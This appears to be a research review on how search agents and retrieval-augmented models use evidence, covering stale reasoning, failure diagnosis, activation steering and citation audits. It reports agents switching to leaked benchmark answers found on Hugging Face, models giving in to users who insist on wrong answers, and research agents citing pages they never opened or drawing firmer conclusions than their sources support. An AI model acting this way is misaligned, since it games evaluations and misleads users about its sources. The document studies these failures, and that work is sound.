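Search results usually include irrelevant text, which makes models less likely to follow a correction. When irrelevant paragraphs were added, the share of answers that followed the current evidence under the separate call fell from 60.1% to 45.5% for Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA, and from 62.1% to 41.3% for gpt-oss-20b on MuSiQue. Gemma4-E4B changed less, going from 74.2% to 73.9% on HotpotQA. In three of the six combinations of model and question set, answers now followed the outdated reasoning more often than the current evidence, even with a separate call.

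Whether the correction fits the model's parametric memory also matters. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, with the separate call only. It followed the evidence in 77.9% of conflicts when the paragraphs gave the original answer, but in 38.9% when they gave the edited one. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since an edited paragraph can still contain clues to the original answer, and the comparison covers only 149 pairs. The edited case resembles an everyday update, such as a change of prime minister, where the new page contradicts both the saved reasoning and what the model learned in training.

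Larger models did only slightly better under continuation. On the HotpotQA pairs that all four Qwen3 sizes shared, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the new evidence 8.7% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 21.4% of the time. None of the models tested under continuation is close to the current frontier, so stronger models may behave differently.

### Replacing the reasoning

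Both configurations have a drawback for inspection and control. Under continuation, the saved reasoning predicts the answer well, and an operator can often change the answer by editing the conclusion, much as Yao and colleagues proposed for ReAct. But for the same reason, correcting a document often has no effect. With a separate call, corrections change the answer more often, but the saved reasoning may then support an answer that the model didn't give.

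Jia and Mu describe a similar dilemma for anyone monitoring a model's reasoning. The model can ignore what it wrote on easy tasks, so a monitor learns little from the text. On hard tasks the model relies more on the text, but it may follow an error there before the monitor can step in. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, still argue for evaluating the reasoning itself, because a score for correct answers gives little help in finding what went wrong.

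Li and colleagues tried two remedies with Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. The first was an instruction to check each step of the old reasoning and to answer from the evidence if the two disagreed. The second was to have the model reason again from the current paragraphs, with the old reasoning supplied as notes that might be outdated or wrong.

| Method | Follows current evidence | Repeats the outdated conclusion |
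|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 14.1% | 72.2% |
| Continuation with an instruction to verify | 12.9% | 73.6% |
| Separate answer call | 60.1% | 34.0% |
| New reasoning | 86.6% | 4.4% |

The instruction to verify had no useful effect, but the model had no room to follow it because the software still closed the thinking block before the model could write anything. The average length of the reasoning and answer together grew by only 0.2 tokens. This is good evidence against relying on an extra sentence in the prompt, but not evidence that checking fails when a model has room to do it.

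New reasoning came close to the 90.2% accuracy the model achieved when it first reasoned from the same paragraphs. It also gives an inspector a record of reasoning based on the current evidence. However, it requires about twice as much generated text, 145 tokens per answer instead of 77, counting the old reasoning in both cases.

Li and colleagues also replaced bad reasoning without showing the model the old version. They used HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had got wrong both under continuation and with a separate call, after reasoning from irrelevant paragraphs alone. Adding the right paragraphs but keeping the old reasoning fixed 4.1% of these answers under continuation and 32.4% with a separate call. Replacing the old reasoning with reasoning based on the right paragraphs fixed 49.8% and 49.7% respectively, so the configuration then made almost no difference.

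## Finding where a search agent went wrong

Li and colleagues put the right paragraphs directly into the model's input, whereas a search agent has to retrieve them itself. It may never find the page with the answer, find it but not open it, or open it and still answer wrongly. These failures need different fixes, but all three can produce the same wrong answer.

Search logs are most useful for finding where a search agent went wrong, because they show when the evidence never reached the model, which is enough to locate a large share of failures. If the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly, finding out why usually requires rerunning the agent with something changed.

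### Six agents on the same questions

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human annotators had marked the relevant documents and, among these, the "gold" documents (about three per question) from which a reader could derive the answer. All six agents used the same search engine, which returned five results per query, and could open any document in full.

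With these labels, software can sort the failures by checking the log. Liu and colleagues call a failure a retrieval gap if no gold document ever came up, and a utilization gap if at least one did. Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of errors for five of the six agents. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had almost the same accuracy as DeepSeek V4 Pro (69.2% and 68.6%), but slightly more than half of its errors came after it had found a gold document. Excluding runs that ended without an answer, that share was about three quarters. A developer who saw only the accuracy scores would have no reason to repair these two agents differently.

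In the logs, long searches are also associated with wrong answers. The least accurate agent, gpt-oss-120b, made a median of 33 searches per question and got 38.0% right, while the most accurate, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 and got 74.1% right. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were two to three times as long as those that ended in a right one. Liu and colleagues sensibly treat long searches as a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since an agent that hasn't found the answer keeps looking.

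They compared agents on 366 questions for which some agents found a gold document and others didn't. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others, so a log that shows no gold document is a very good predictor of failure on this benchmark. Because the comparison is within questions, differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap.

It is weaker evidence about why the successful agents succeeded, because better agents may be better at both searching and reasoning. When Liu and colleagues controlled for how much of the gold evidence each agent had found, the stronger agents' advantage over gpt-oss-120b shrank by 56–60%, leaving much of it to be explained by other abilities.

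Parametric memory is the harder problem, because an agent can use it to guess the answer, search for that answer by name, and then both find the gold document and answer correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate skilled searching from searching informed by prior knowledge. But they also treat the 2.2% as a limit on how often agents answer from memory, which doesn't follow if agents usually find the gold document too when the answer is in their memory.

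*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives reason to think they often do. It tested three of the same models without tools, and they answered 22.5–25.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search a version of the BrowseComp-Plus collection with all the supporting documents removed, their scores fell to 2.3–9.4%. The models did much worse when they searched and found no support than when they didn't search.

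Removing the documents is an intervention, and it confirms that they affect the answers, but they needn't be the source of those answers. The models could produce some of them from memory, and apparently dropped them when the search found no support or returned something misleading. In an ordinary run, a gold document may influence the answer only by confirming a guess. In that case, anyone who reads the log as a record of how the model found the answer will be wrong about where it came from.

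### A page in the results may still be unread

Liu and colleagues count a gold document as found when it appears in the search results. The agent sees only an excerpt of up to 512 tokens unless it opens the page, and the agents typically opened one to three pages per question. If the answer was outside the excerpt and the agent didn't open the page, it never saw the answer, but the error still counts as a utilization gap. Some of Kimi's failures may be of this kind.

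A search tool can also drop the evidence before the agent sees it. Many tools retrieve whole pages and then use a separate component to pick out passages. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced 370 supporting passages that had reached this component. The tool returned 41.4% of them to the agent immediately and another 15.9% later in the search, but never returned the remaining 42.7%. A log of what the agent received can therefore list the right page without showing that the tool discarded the useful part.

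To test whether leaving out supporting text affected the agent, Qian and colleagues replayed searches up to a point where the tool had omitted all the available support, then swapped in a supporting passage from the same page. Over 30 questions, right answers rose from 19 to 24, and the average number of further searches fell from 10.7 to 3.9. All five extra right answers came from one of the two batches of questions. In the other, the agent got 8 of 11 right either way, so the effect on accuracy is plausible but uncertain.

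### Intervening at one stage after another

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested several stages on the same benchmark. They had a model answer from memory, kept a wrong answer, and placed it at the start of a new conversation as the model's own earlier guess. Then they let the agent search.

In 100 ordinary searches per model, the agent built on Qwen3.5 ended up repeating the wrong guess 10 times, and the one built on Nemotron (a small open-weight Nvidia model) did so 21 times. The logs show that Qwen3.5's searches had returned a gold page in eight of its 10 cases, and it had opened the page in three. But Nemotron's searches had not returned a gold page in any of its 21 cases.

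The obvious fix for Nemotron, returning more results per search, improved retrieval without clearly improving accuracy, so measuring retrieval alone would have made the change look successful. Raising the number of results from five to 20 increased the share of gold documents found by 8.6 percentage points, averaged over both agents. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

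Pagadala and colleagues then tested interventions on 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one condition, they put a gold page at the top of the first results. In the other two, they added a passage to the instructions at the start of the conversation. One condition used the decisive passage, and the other used a neutral passage that didn't contain the answer. The table shows how often a gold page appeared in the agent's results and how often the agent opened a decisive source. The first figure in each pair is for runs without the wrong guess, and the second is for runs with it.

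| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page in results, ordinary search | 44%, 44% | 42%, 31% |
| Decisive source opened, ordinary search | 24%, 32% | 19%, 8% |
| Decisive source opened, gold page placed first | 40%, 36% | 38%, 46% |

Both agents left the right page unopened more than half the time, even when it was at the top of the list. They saw only a title and a 500-character preview, much less than the agents in Liu and colleagues' comparison saw, so opening the page probably mattered more here. Placing the right page first raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22.0 points. The estimated gain for Nemotron was 10.0 points, with an interval that includes zero.

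Putting the decisive passage in view worked much better. Compared with the neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Some gain was expected, since the passage gives the answer. Each agent's remaining errors are more informative, because failures in search or page-opening can't explain them.

Qwen3.5 got 44 of 50 runs right. Nemotron got only 21 of 51, although it had answered correctly 93 times out of 104 when given the same passages and no search tools. Its main problem at this stage was that it didn't stop searching. In 19 of the 51 runs, it searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, with the decisive passage in its input the whole time, and then returned no text when asked for a final answer. Both models ran with extended thinking switched off, so the rate may be different in normal use.

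The scoring software counted four more of Nemotron's right answers as failures because the model had put the answer line in bold. Scoring faults like this can look like failures of reasoning. In a side test with a small model, all 800 responses were right, but the software rejected any answer followed by a source marker. The model added the marker more often after a wrong answer was replayed, so replaying one seemed to cut the number of right answers from 154 out of 400 to none.

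Liu and colleagues suspect similar losses and attribute up to a fifth of an agent's wrong answers to formatting. But their test is loose, because it counts any wrong answer whose spelling is at least 60% similar to the right one. It would count "1963" when the right answer is "1962", since the two are 75% similar.

### Keeping an earlier answer with the evidence in view

In a larger experiment without search tools, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models excerpts that contained the answer to questions those models had got wrong from memory. They compared accuracy under three conditions. In the first, the conversation contained no earlier answer. In the second, it contained the model's own wrong answer, stated confidently ("The answer is ..."). In the third, a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

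| Model | Accuracy with no earlier answer | Change with confident earlier answer | Change with insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron | 73.2% | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

Three of the models nearly always corrected their own confident earlier answers. Nemotron often didn't, even when given the same passages. The earlier answer resembles the stale reasoning that Li and colleagues replayed, but it is only a single line of conversation.

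The insistent user made the models lose more correct answers, and in different ways. With no earlier answer, Nemotron had answered 383 questions correctly and gpt-oss-120b had answered 468. Nemotron switched to the user's wrong answer on 166 of its 383. gpt-oss-120b lost 67 of its 468 correct answers, but switched to the user's answer on only 19. In 34 cases it said that it couldn't determine the answer, which may be partly because the user asked it to confirm something it couldn't confirm. The insistent message changed the speaker, the wording and the task together, so we can't attribute its effect to social pressure alone.

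None of this would show up in a search log, because the passages were identical in every condition.

### One failed episode as a decision tree

Pagadala and colleagues open with an employee who asks a company's search assistant to check a refund rule it has already got wrong. Suppose the assistant first said customers have 30 days to claim a refund, the current policy gives them 14, and the assistant says 30 again after searching. These details are invented, but the same questions apply to a real failure.

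| Stage | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Did the policy page appear in any list of results? | The log |
| Opened | Did the assistant open the page? | The log |
| Delivered | Did the sentence with "14 days" reach the model? | The log, if it keeps the exact text |
| Believed | Did the earlier answer override that sentence? | An intervention |
| Answered | Did the run end with a usable answer, and if not, what stopped it? | The log |

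Suppose the log shows that the policy page came second in the results and that the assistant opened it. Pagadala and colleagues' software cut every page off after 6,000 characters. If the company's software does the same, and the refund sentence comes later than that, the failure was in delivery, because the software never passed the sentence to the model. A better search engine wouldn't have helped, and neither would telling the model to read more carefully.

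If the sentence did reach the model and the run ended normally with "30 days", the log is of little further use in explaining the error. The model may have stuck to its earlier answer, overlooked the sentence, or relied on an outdated copy of the policy elsewhere in the results. The first test is to rerun the final step with the same passages but without the earlier answer. If the assistant now usually says 14, the earlier answer was probably responsible. If it still says 30, the next test is to delete the outdated copy.

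A single rerun proves little because accuracy can vary between identical runs. When Pagadala and colleagues repeated the same set of searches with Qwen3.5 and changed nothing, accuracy went from 29% to 25%.

There may also be problems beyond the first failed stage. If the policy page never appeared in the results, the assistant couldn't have read it in that run, but it might not have opened the page even if it had appeared. Nemotron might have kept searching even after receiving the sentence.

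Even the branches we can settle from the log require knowing which page is the right one. BrowseComp-Plus has human labels for this, but most real searches don't. When Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the open web, they used a language model to judge whether each agent had gathered enough evidence. The model attributed 68–88% of errors to retrieval, but those figures depend on how accurate its judgments were.

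### Right answers from the wrong page

Working backwards from wrong answers misses runs that reached the right answer for a bad reason. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found such runs in the logs of three Perplexity search agents. The agents were taking public tests of knowledge and reasoning, and some of their searches returned copies of the tests, with the answers, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. In one run, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the copied dataset, and switched to the dataset's answer.

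Software flagged a question when the log contained a Hugging Face address that included the test's name. It flagged about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems, and 1–4% of questions from the other two tests, SimpleQA and GPQA. The check is crude because it misses copies on other sites and can flag unrelated datasets. For Humanity's Last Exam, it searched for the letters "hle", which also appear in "athlete".

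The log showed that the agents had encountered the leak. To test whether it influenced their answers, Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Blocking the site also revealed an effect on GPQA for one of the three agents, although the agents had originally been no more accurate on its flagged questions than on the rest. Overall scores barely changed, since even a 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total by only about half a point.

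Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the contents of pages as well as their addresses. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, taken from Indian medical entrance exams, it retrieved the answer along with the question nearly a quarter of the time. A suspicious address alone was not associated with a higher score. The agent scored 86.1% on the MedMCQA questions where it retrieved a suspicious address and 90.2% on those where it didn't. When it retrieved a page with the answer, it scored over 90%, and usually more than 97%. The groups of questions may differ in difficulty, but these results are a good reason not to assume that the agent copied the answer whenever a suspicious address appears.

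What counts as a leak isn't always clear. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources, never found a leaked answer on 100 MedQA questions, which come from US medical licensing exams. On PubMedQA, whose questions were written from research abstracts, Wang and colleagues report a leakage rate of 78%. But a good researcher would also find the study that a medical question is about.

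Wang and colleagues could see the pages visited by Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, but not its full search. On 60 of the 100 MedQA questions, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But Gemini could already answer nearly all the questions without those pages, scoring 97% without search and 99% with it.

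## What happens inside the model when it uses or cites a passage

We can't tell from Gemini's log whether an answer came from the pages the model visited or from its memory. Most of the tests so far change the text that goes into a model and compare the text that comes out. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also record and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

This work has produced a fairly detailed account of what makes one model add a citation, and several ways to increase models' reliance on either their documents or their memory. It has been much less useful for finding out where a particular answer came from.

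### Activations and how to replace them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the layer adds two updates to it:

new activation = old activation + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between positions, so an attention head working on the end of a question can bring in information from a word in a document. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, and researchers often credit them with recalling facts stored in the weights. Attention can also move a fact that the model recalled at an earlier position, so separating attention updates from feed-forward updates doesn't reliably separate what came from the document from what came from the weights.

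Researchers use activation patching to find out what an activation does. They run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Like deleting a passage, this is an intervention, but it leaves the input text unchanged.

### How Llama decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* applies patching to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran single-fact questions from PopQA twice each, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They prompted the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

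In their example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for that capital. After the answer, the model can either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The difference between its scores for these two tokens, D, measures how strongly it prefers to cite. The effect of a patch is then

effect = (D after patch − D with irrelevant document) / (D with relevant document − D with irrelevant document)

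Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. A patch that raises D from −2 to 1 has an effect of 3/6, so it restores half of the preference for citing.

The decision to cite starts with a name that appears in both the document and the question. A feed-forward layer at the very start of the network changes the activation for "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is worded identically in both runs, copying the activation at its "Uganda" from one run to the other restored or broke the citation. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then add to the effect. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30% of it. Later components raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop, but the measure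 can't distinguish making a citation more likely from making the end of the sentence less likely.

The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the components they had found. A factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. The components also mattered on HotpotQA, where the model has several documents to choose from, but the share of responses citing exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. Across all of PopQA, strengthening the components added correct citations and a few spurious ones. Changing their strength seems to affect mainly how readily the model cites, and to a lesser extent how well it chooses what to cite.

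The researchers did not trace the components that produce the answer, so it is unknown whether the same components do both jobs. They expected that if a citation depended on taking the answer from the document, the activation at the answer token would be among the main causes of the citation, but it was not. They suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering.

That is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it, because it varies whether the document is relevant, not whether the model used it. The document would be relevant and the names would match whether the model took "Kampala" from the document or from memory. A better test would use altered facts, as Abbas and colleagues did, to separate answers that follow the document from answers that follow memory, and then compare the citing components in the two groups.

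The result fits the planting test loosely, because the planted words came from the answer, while Llama matches a name in the document with one in the question. In both cases, the model may have taken the fact from the document and still chosen the citation by a shallow rule.

### FACTUM's four scores

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked in the model's activations for signs of a bad citation, meaning one whose document doesn't support the statement. They were therefore testing for support, not whether the document influenced the statement. In their example, one source gives the standard dose of a drug as 100 mg and another gives 10 mg. The model writes 100 mg but cites the source that gives 10 mg.

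They compute four scores at the point where the model writes the number of the source:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | How similar the activation for the citation is to an average of the activations for the documents, weighted by attention |
| Attention sink use | The share of attention that goes to the first token of the input |
| Parametric force | The size of the feed-forward update |
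| Pathway alignment | Whether the attention and feed-forward updates point the same way (1), are unrelated (0) or point opposite ways (−1) |

The second score seems odd because the first token contains no information about the documents. Models often direct spare attention to that token, and Dassen and colleagues suspected that this helps models combine information before citing.

Two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, wrote reports from up to 15 documents each. A larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its statement, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of human assessors on a sample of 100. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then learned to detect unsupported citations from the four scores. In the table, AUC is the chance that an unsupported citation is ranked as more suspicious than a supported one, so 0.5 is no better than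 guessing. Precision is the share of flagged citations that were unsupported.

| Method | AUC, 3B | AUC, 8B | Precision, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTUM | 0.715 | 0.737 | 33.4% |
| Earlier internal scores (ReDeEP) | 0.668 | 0.536 | 20.1% |
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 | 23.7% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 37.5% comes from comparing 0.737 with 0.536, the weakest result of the earlier method on the larger model. Perplexity, which only measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, already reaches 0.670, so the four scores add only a modest improvement.

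About 19 in every 100 of the 8B model's citations were unsupported. At these rates, FACTUM would catch roughly 13 of those 19, but about two-thirds of the 39 or so citations it flagged would be false alarms.

With the 3B model, supported citations scored higher on all four measures. With the 8B model, they still scored higher on attention sink use and parametric force, but contextual alignment was inconsistent and pathway alignment was lower with the best classifier. Dassen and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers reinforce each other in small models and contribute separately in larger ones. I doubt the evidence is strong enough to support this. With the other two classifiers they tried, supported citations had higher pathway alignment in the 8B model too. The study also compared only two models, and it used every component of the smaller one but only the most predictive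 quarter of the larger one.

FACTUM also argues that memory helps with citing, because parametric force (the size of the feed-forward updates) was higher for supported citations in both models. On this view, the model checks the document against what it already knows. But post-rationalization would leave much the same trace, since it also draws on memory and can produce a supported citation, which FACTUM's labels count as correct. Parametric force is also only indirect evidence of recall.

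### A direction between context and memory

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Steering means moving that point along a chosen direction while the model runs. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found one such direction that controls whether the model relies on the context or on its memory.

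In one experiment, models received a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, followed by a question and an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. The right answer was Paris under the first instruction and London under the second, and a model had to get both right to score. After some training on this task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95%.

To find where the model made the choice, Minder and colleagues swapped attention updates between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Swapping the updates in layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer, although the model did not settle on the word "London" until after layer 24. This suggests that it chose a source before it fetched the answer. Swapping attention updates could also replace one remembered answer with another, such as Rome with Paris, which is a good reason not to credit recall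 to the feed-forward layers alone.

They then learned a single direction, u, at layer 16. They adjusted u until copying only the value along it, from the prompt with the opposite instruction, made the model switch answers. To steer the model without any instruction, they set that value by hand:

steered activation = activation − (u · activation) u + c u

The middle term removes the model's own value along u, and the last term adds c in its place, which was 6 for context and −6 for memory. Without the instructions, the trained model still got 83% of pairs right.

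The same direction also worked on models related to that one. The ordinary instruct version, which had never been trained on the task, scored 73% with steering, far higher than with written instructions. The base version scored 0% without worked examples in the prompt but did very well with them. Minder and colleagues used the same method to find directions in Gemma-2 and Mistral models, though each model family needed its own direction. Steering worked best when the context stated the answer outright and less well when the answer took another step of reasoning, as it ordinarily does when a search agent answers a question that draws on several articles.

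### Steering with real documents

Later work finds such directions more cheaply. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, average a model's activations over many questions asked alone, average them again with a conflicting passage in front, and subtract. They add a multiple of the difference at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. A positive multiple favours memory and a negative one favours the passage. These are the shares of answers that gave only the requested source's answer, on questions where a passage contradicted something the model knew:

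| Model | Memory: before → after steering | Passage: before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

This beat Minder and colleagues' method in every column. But it is still far from reliable, since Llama failed to follow the requested source more than 40% of the time, whichever source that was.

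The gains are smaller with realistic documents, since following the passages more closely can't help much when the passages are poor. When Lou and colleagues steered models towards the supplied text, scores rose by 5 to 20 points on RGB, a test with deliberately false evidence, but by only 1.1 to 2.5 points on CRAG, whose retrieved passages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant.

Steering can also reduce accuracy when no passage conflicts with the model's memory. On questions that the unsteered model always got right in this setting, accuracy fell to 81–98% with steering towards memory and to 86–92% with steering towards context. An operator would therefore want to check for a conflict first and steer only when there is one.

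It is also unclear what the direction represents. Lou and colleagues repeated the subtraction with passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant to the question. The resulting directions steered less strongly but were very similar to the original (a cosine similarity of about 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means identical). The original direction may therefore partly represent the difference between having a passage and not having one.

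Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, report that it is easier to make a model copy from its context than recall from memory. In three small models, inducing recall took ten times the steering strength, worked only at the tokens naming the false answer, and often damaged fluency. Inducing copying took less effort but did not always succeed more often. On PopQA, their best settings for Gemma2-2B induced recall in 66% of cases and copying in 34%. Lou and colleagues' results don't show a consistent asymmetry, since steering towards memory produced the larger gain in three of their four models.

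### Whether the model uses the direction by itself

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* uses naturally occurring values to test whether unedited models use such a direction. The researchers gave models a false claim in two versions, one firm ("The grass is definitely purple") and one that called the same claim an unverified rumor. Models followed the firm version much more often. The researchers then used prompts with true claims to find, at several layers, the direction along which the firm and rumor versions differ. Finally, they swapped the values along that direction between matching prompts with false claims.

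The swap shrank the gap between firm claims and rumors by 68% in a Qwen model, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. The paper describes this as reproducing 30–68% of the shift, which is generous, because swapping a direction that carried the whole effect would reverse the gap, not just close it. By that standard, the direction carried about a third of the effect in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. This is still good evidence that unedited models use something along this direction, together with other things.

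It also transferred poorly between subjects. A direction learned from questions about colors closed 9% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57% for a direction learned from materials. For facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one subject separated firm claims from rumors on the other almost perfectly, but swapping values along it at any single layer hardly changed the model's answers.

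A score that only reads activations, such as FACTUM, can track a property accurately without measuring anything the model used. Lou and colleagues' direction carried over between datasets, but they chose how strongly to push the activations along it, and a strong push may have an effect even if the model's own variation along that direction does not.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes two ways steering might change an answer: it might give the model a different state to work from, or only bias it towards a certain output. The researchers trained models to write out the running state of a simple system, then edited the internal representation of one state without changing the text. The models applied the next operation to the edited state, so an edit can change what a model works from. The researchers caution that not every edit that changes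 behaviour does this. For a search agent, the equivalent test would be whether steering towards a passage also changes the conclusions the model then draws from it.

### Training with retrieval heads switched off

Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, mainly copy information from the context into the output. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) switched off up to 100 of these heads in Llama-2 models. The more they switched off, the less the documents supported the models' long answers. Switching off other heads at random had no significant effect. This is direct evidence that the models rely at least partly on retrieval heads to use documents.

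Their method, RHIO, turns the damage into training data. With the heads off, a model makes mistakes much like its ordinary ones, such as leaving out information or inventing it. RHIO trains a model on good answers that begin with one marker and on these damaged answers, which begin with another. When the finished model answers a question, software computes its scores for the next token under both markers and combines them:

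score = 1.2 × score with the good marker − 0.2 × score with the bad marker

Suppose two words each score 3 with the good marker, but with the bad marker the first scores 1 and the second scores 4. Their final scores are 3.4 and 2.8, so the model becomes less likely to choose the second word, which is more strongly associated with unsupported answers. As with Self-RAG's weights, an operator can change the 0.2 without retraining the model.

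An automatic checker found that the documents supported 82.4% of the 7B model's statements, compared with 73.0% when the model was trained in the ordinary way on good answers. GPT-4o, prompted to be faithful, scored 82.3%. Some of the gain may come from less complete answers. On one set of questions requiring simple explanations, the 7B model's answers covered 42.1% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training and 59.0% for GPT-4o.

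Huang and colleagues call the supported statements faithful, but the checker only compares the statements with the text of the documents. To test whether the finished model took those statements from the documents, one could switch off its retrieval heads and see which statements it still produces.

### Search agents

In nearly all of these experiments, the model received all its text at once before answering. Search-G1's predictors come closest to an internal measure for a trained search agent, but they needed regular refitting during training, so a score that works on one version of an agent may fail on the next.

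Several turns of searching make the problem harder, because a passage such as the one naming Linda Lingle can affect the answer by changing a later query. FACTUM's scores cover only the moment when the model writes the citation. Steering is also harder, because a search agent receives new text after every search. Lou and colleagues add their direction at the end of the prompt, but with a search agent someone would have to decide after which searches to add it.

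Researchers have made more progress on how models decide whether to use a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction behind that decision. The instructions around a request create a default tendency to call a tool, and the content of the request can suppress it. If trained search agents work the same way, some queries in a log result from that default rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering could reduce or increase tool use in five models. Reducing it worked better when a model could manage without the tool than when it needed to look something up. The paper notes that dependence between turns makes some of its results harder to interpret.

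### A warning beside a citation

Dassen and colleagues propose that software print an asterisk beside any citation with suspicious scores. To show why readers might need one, they deliberately included a false citation to Shakespeare in their introduction and disclosed it at the end of the paper.

An asterisk would show a reader which citation to check first, but it would not explain the answer, because the four scores don't identify the passage the model relied on or what it would have written without that passage. Researchers can use patching to answer such questions for a single case, but they need a second input for comparison and many extra runs. It would be sensible to use the scores, which take little compute, to pick out suspect answers, and then rerun the model on those questions with the cited passage altered or removed.

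Only someone with access to the activations can do the first part. Lou and colleagues note that their method can't be applied directly to models available only through a company's interface. The company would have to compute the scores and decide whether to show them.

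## What readers can check in deployed search assistants

People who use a commercial search assistant get an answer with links, and they can open a link to check whether the page supports the claim. They can't inspect the model's activations, and they usually can't see its whole search log. Auditors do much the same check on thousands of claims. Their results vary widely, but every audit finds claims that the cited pages don't support, and no audit can show which pages influenced a given answer.

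Readers can often tell whether a claim is true by checking whether the sources support it, but that check isn't enough to predict what the assistant will say next or to correct the assistant.

### What the products show

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared how nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, displayed their sources in July 2025. All nine put references in the text of the answer. Eight gave clickable addresses, seven showed something when the user hovered over a reference, and six also listed sources in a sidebar. These details have probably changed since.

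Readers see the references an assistant displays, which may differ from the pages it retrieved. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating displayed citations as a complete retrieval trace, and points to work that distinguishes the pages an assistant apparently visited from those it cited. A page the assistant used only to decide what to search for next, like the one naming Linda Lingle, might not appear among the references.

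A list of sources can also be too long. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of nine product set-ups, found that You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left about two thirds of them uncited.

Some assistants also show their reasoning or a summary of it. Summarizing adds another way for the account to differ from what the model did, and readers have no full log to check it against.

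Researchers who collect traces can see more than readers can. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) recorded which pages two models opened while writing 65 reports each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the 496 documents it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of 1,458. In about two thirds of the reports, neither model opened any cited page. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, so a reader who follows one of its links may well see more of the page than the model did.

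### Conclusions stronger than their sources

The same researchers audited seven systems for smoothing, their term for drawing a conclusion firmer or broader than the cited documents justify. One report, on how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old knowledge, concluded that protection for important parameters should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". But its cited documents also contained evidence that freezing works. A reader who opened a page about soft protection would have found support for the conclusion and no sign of the conflicting evidence.

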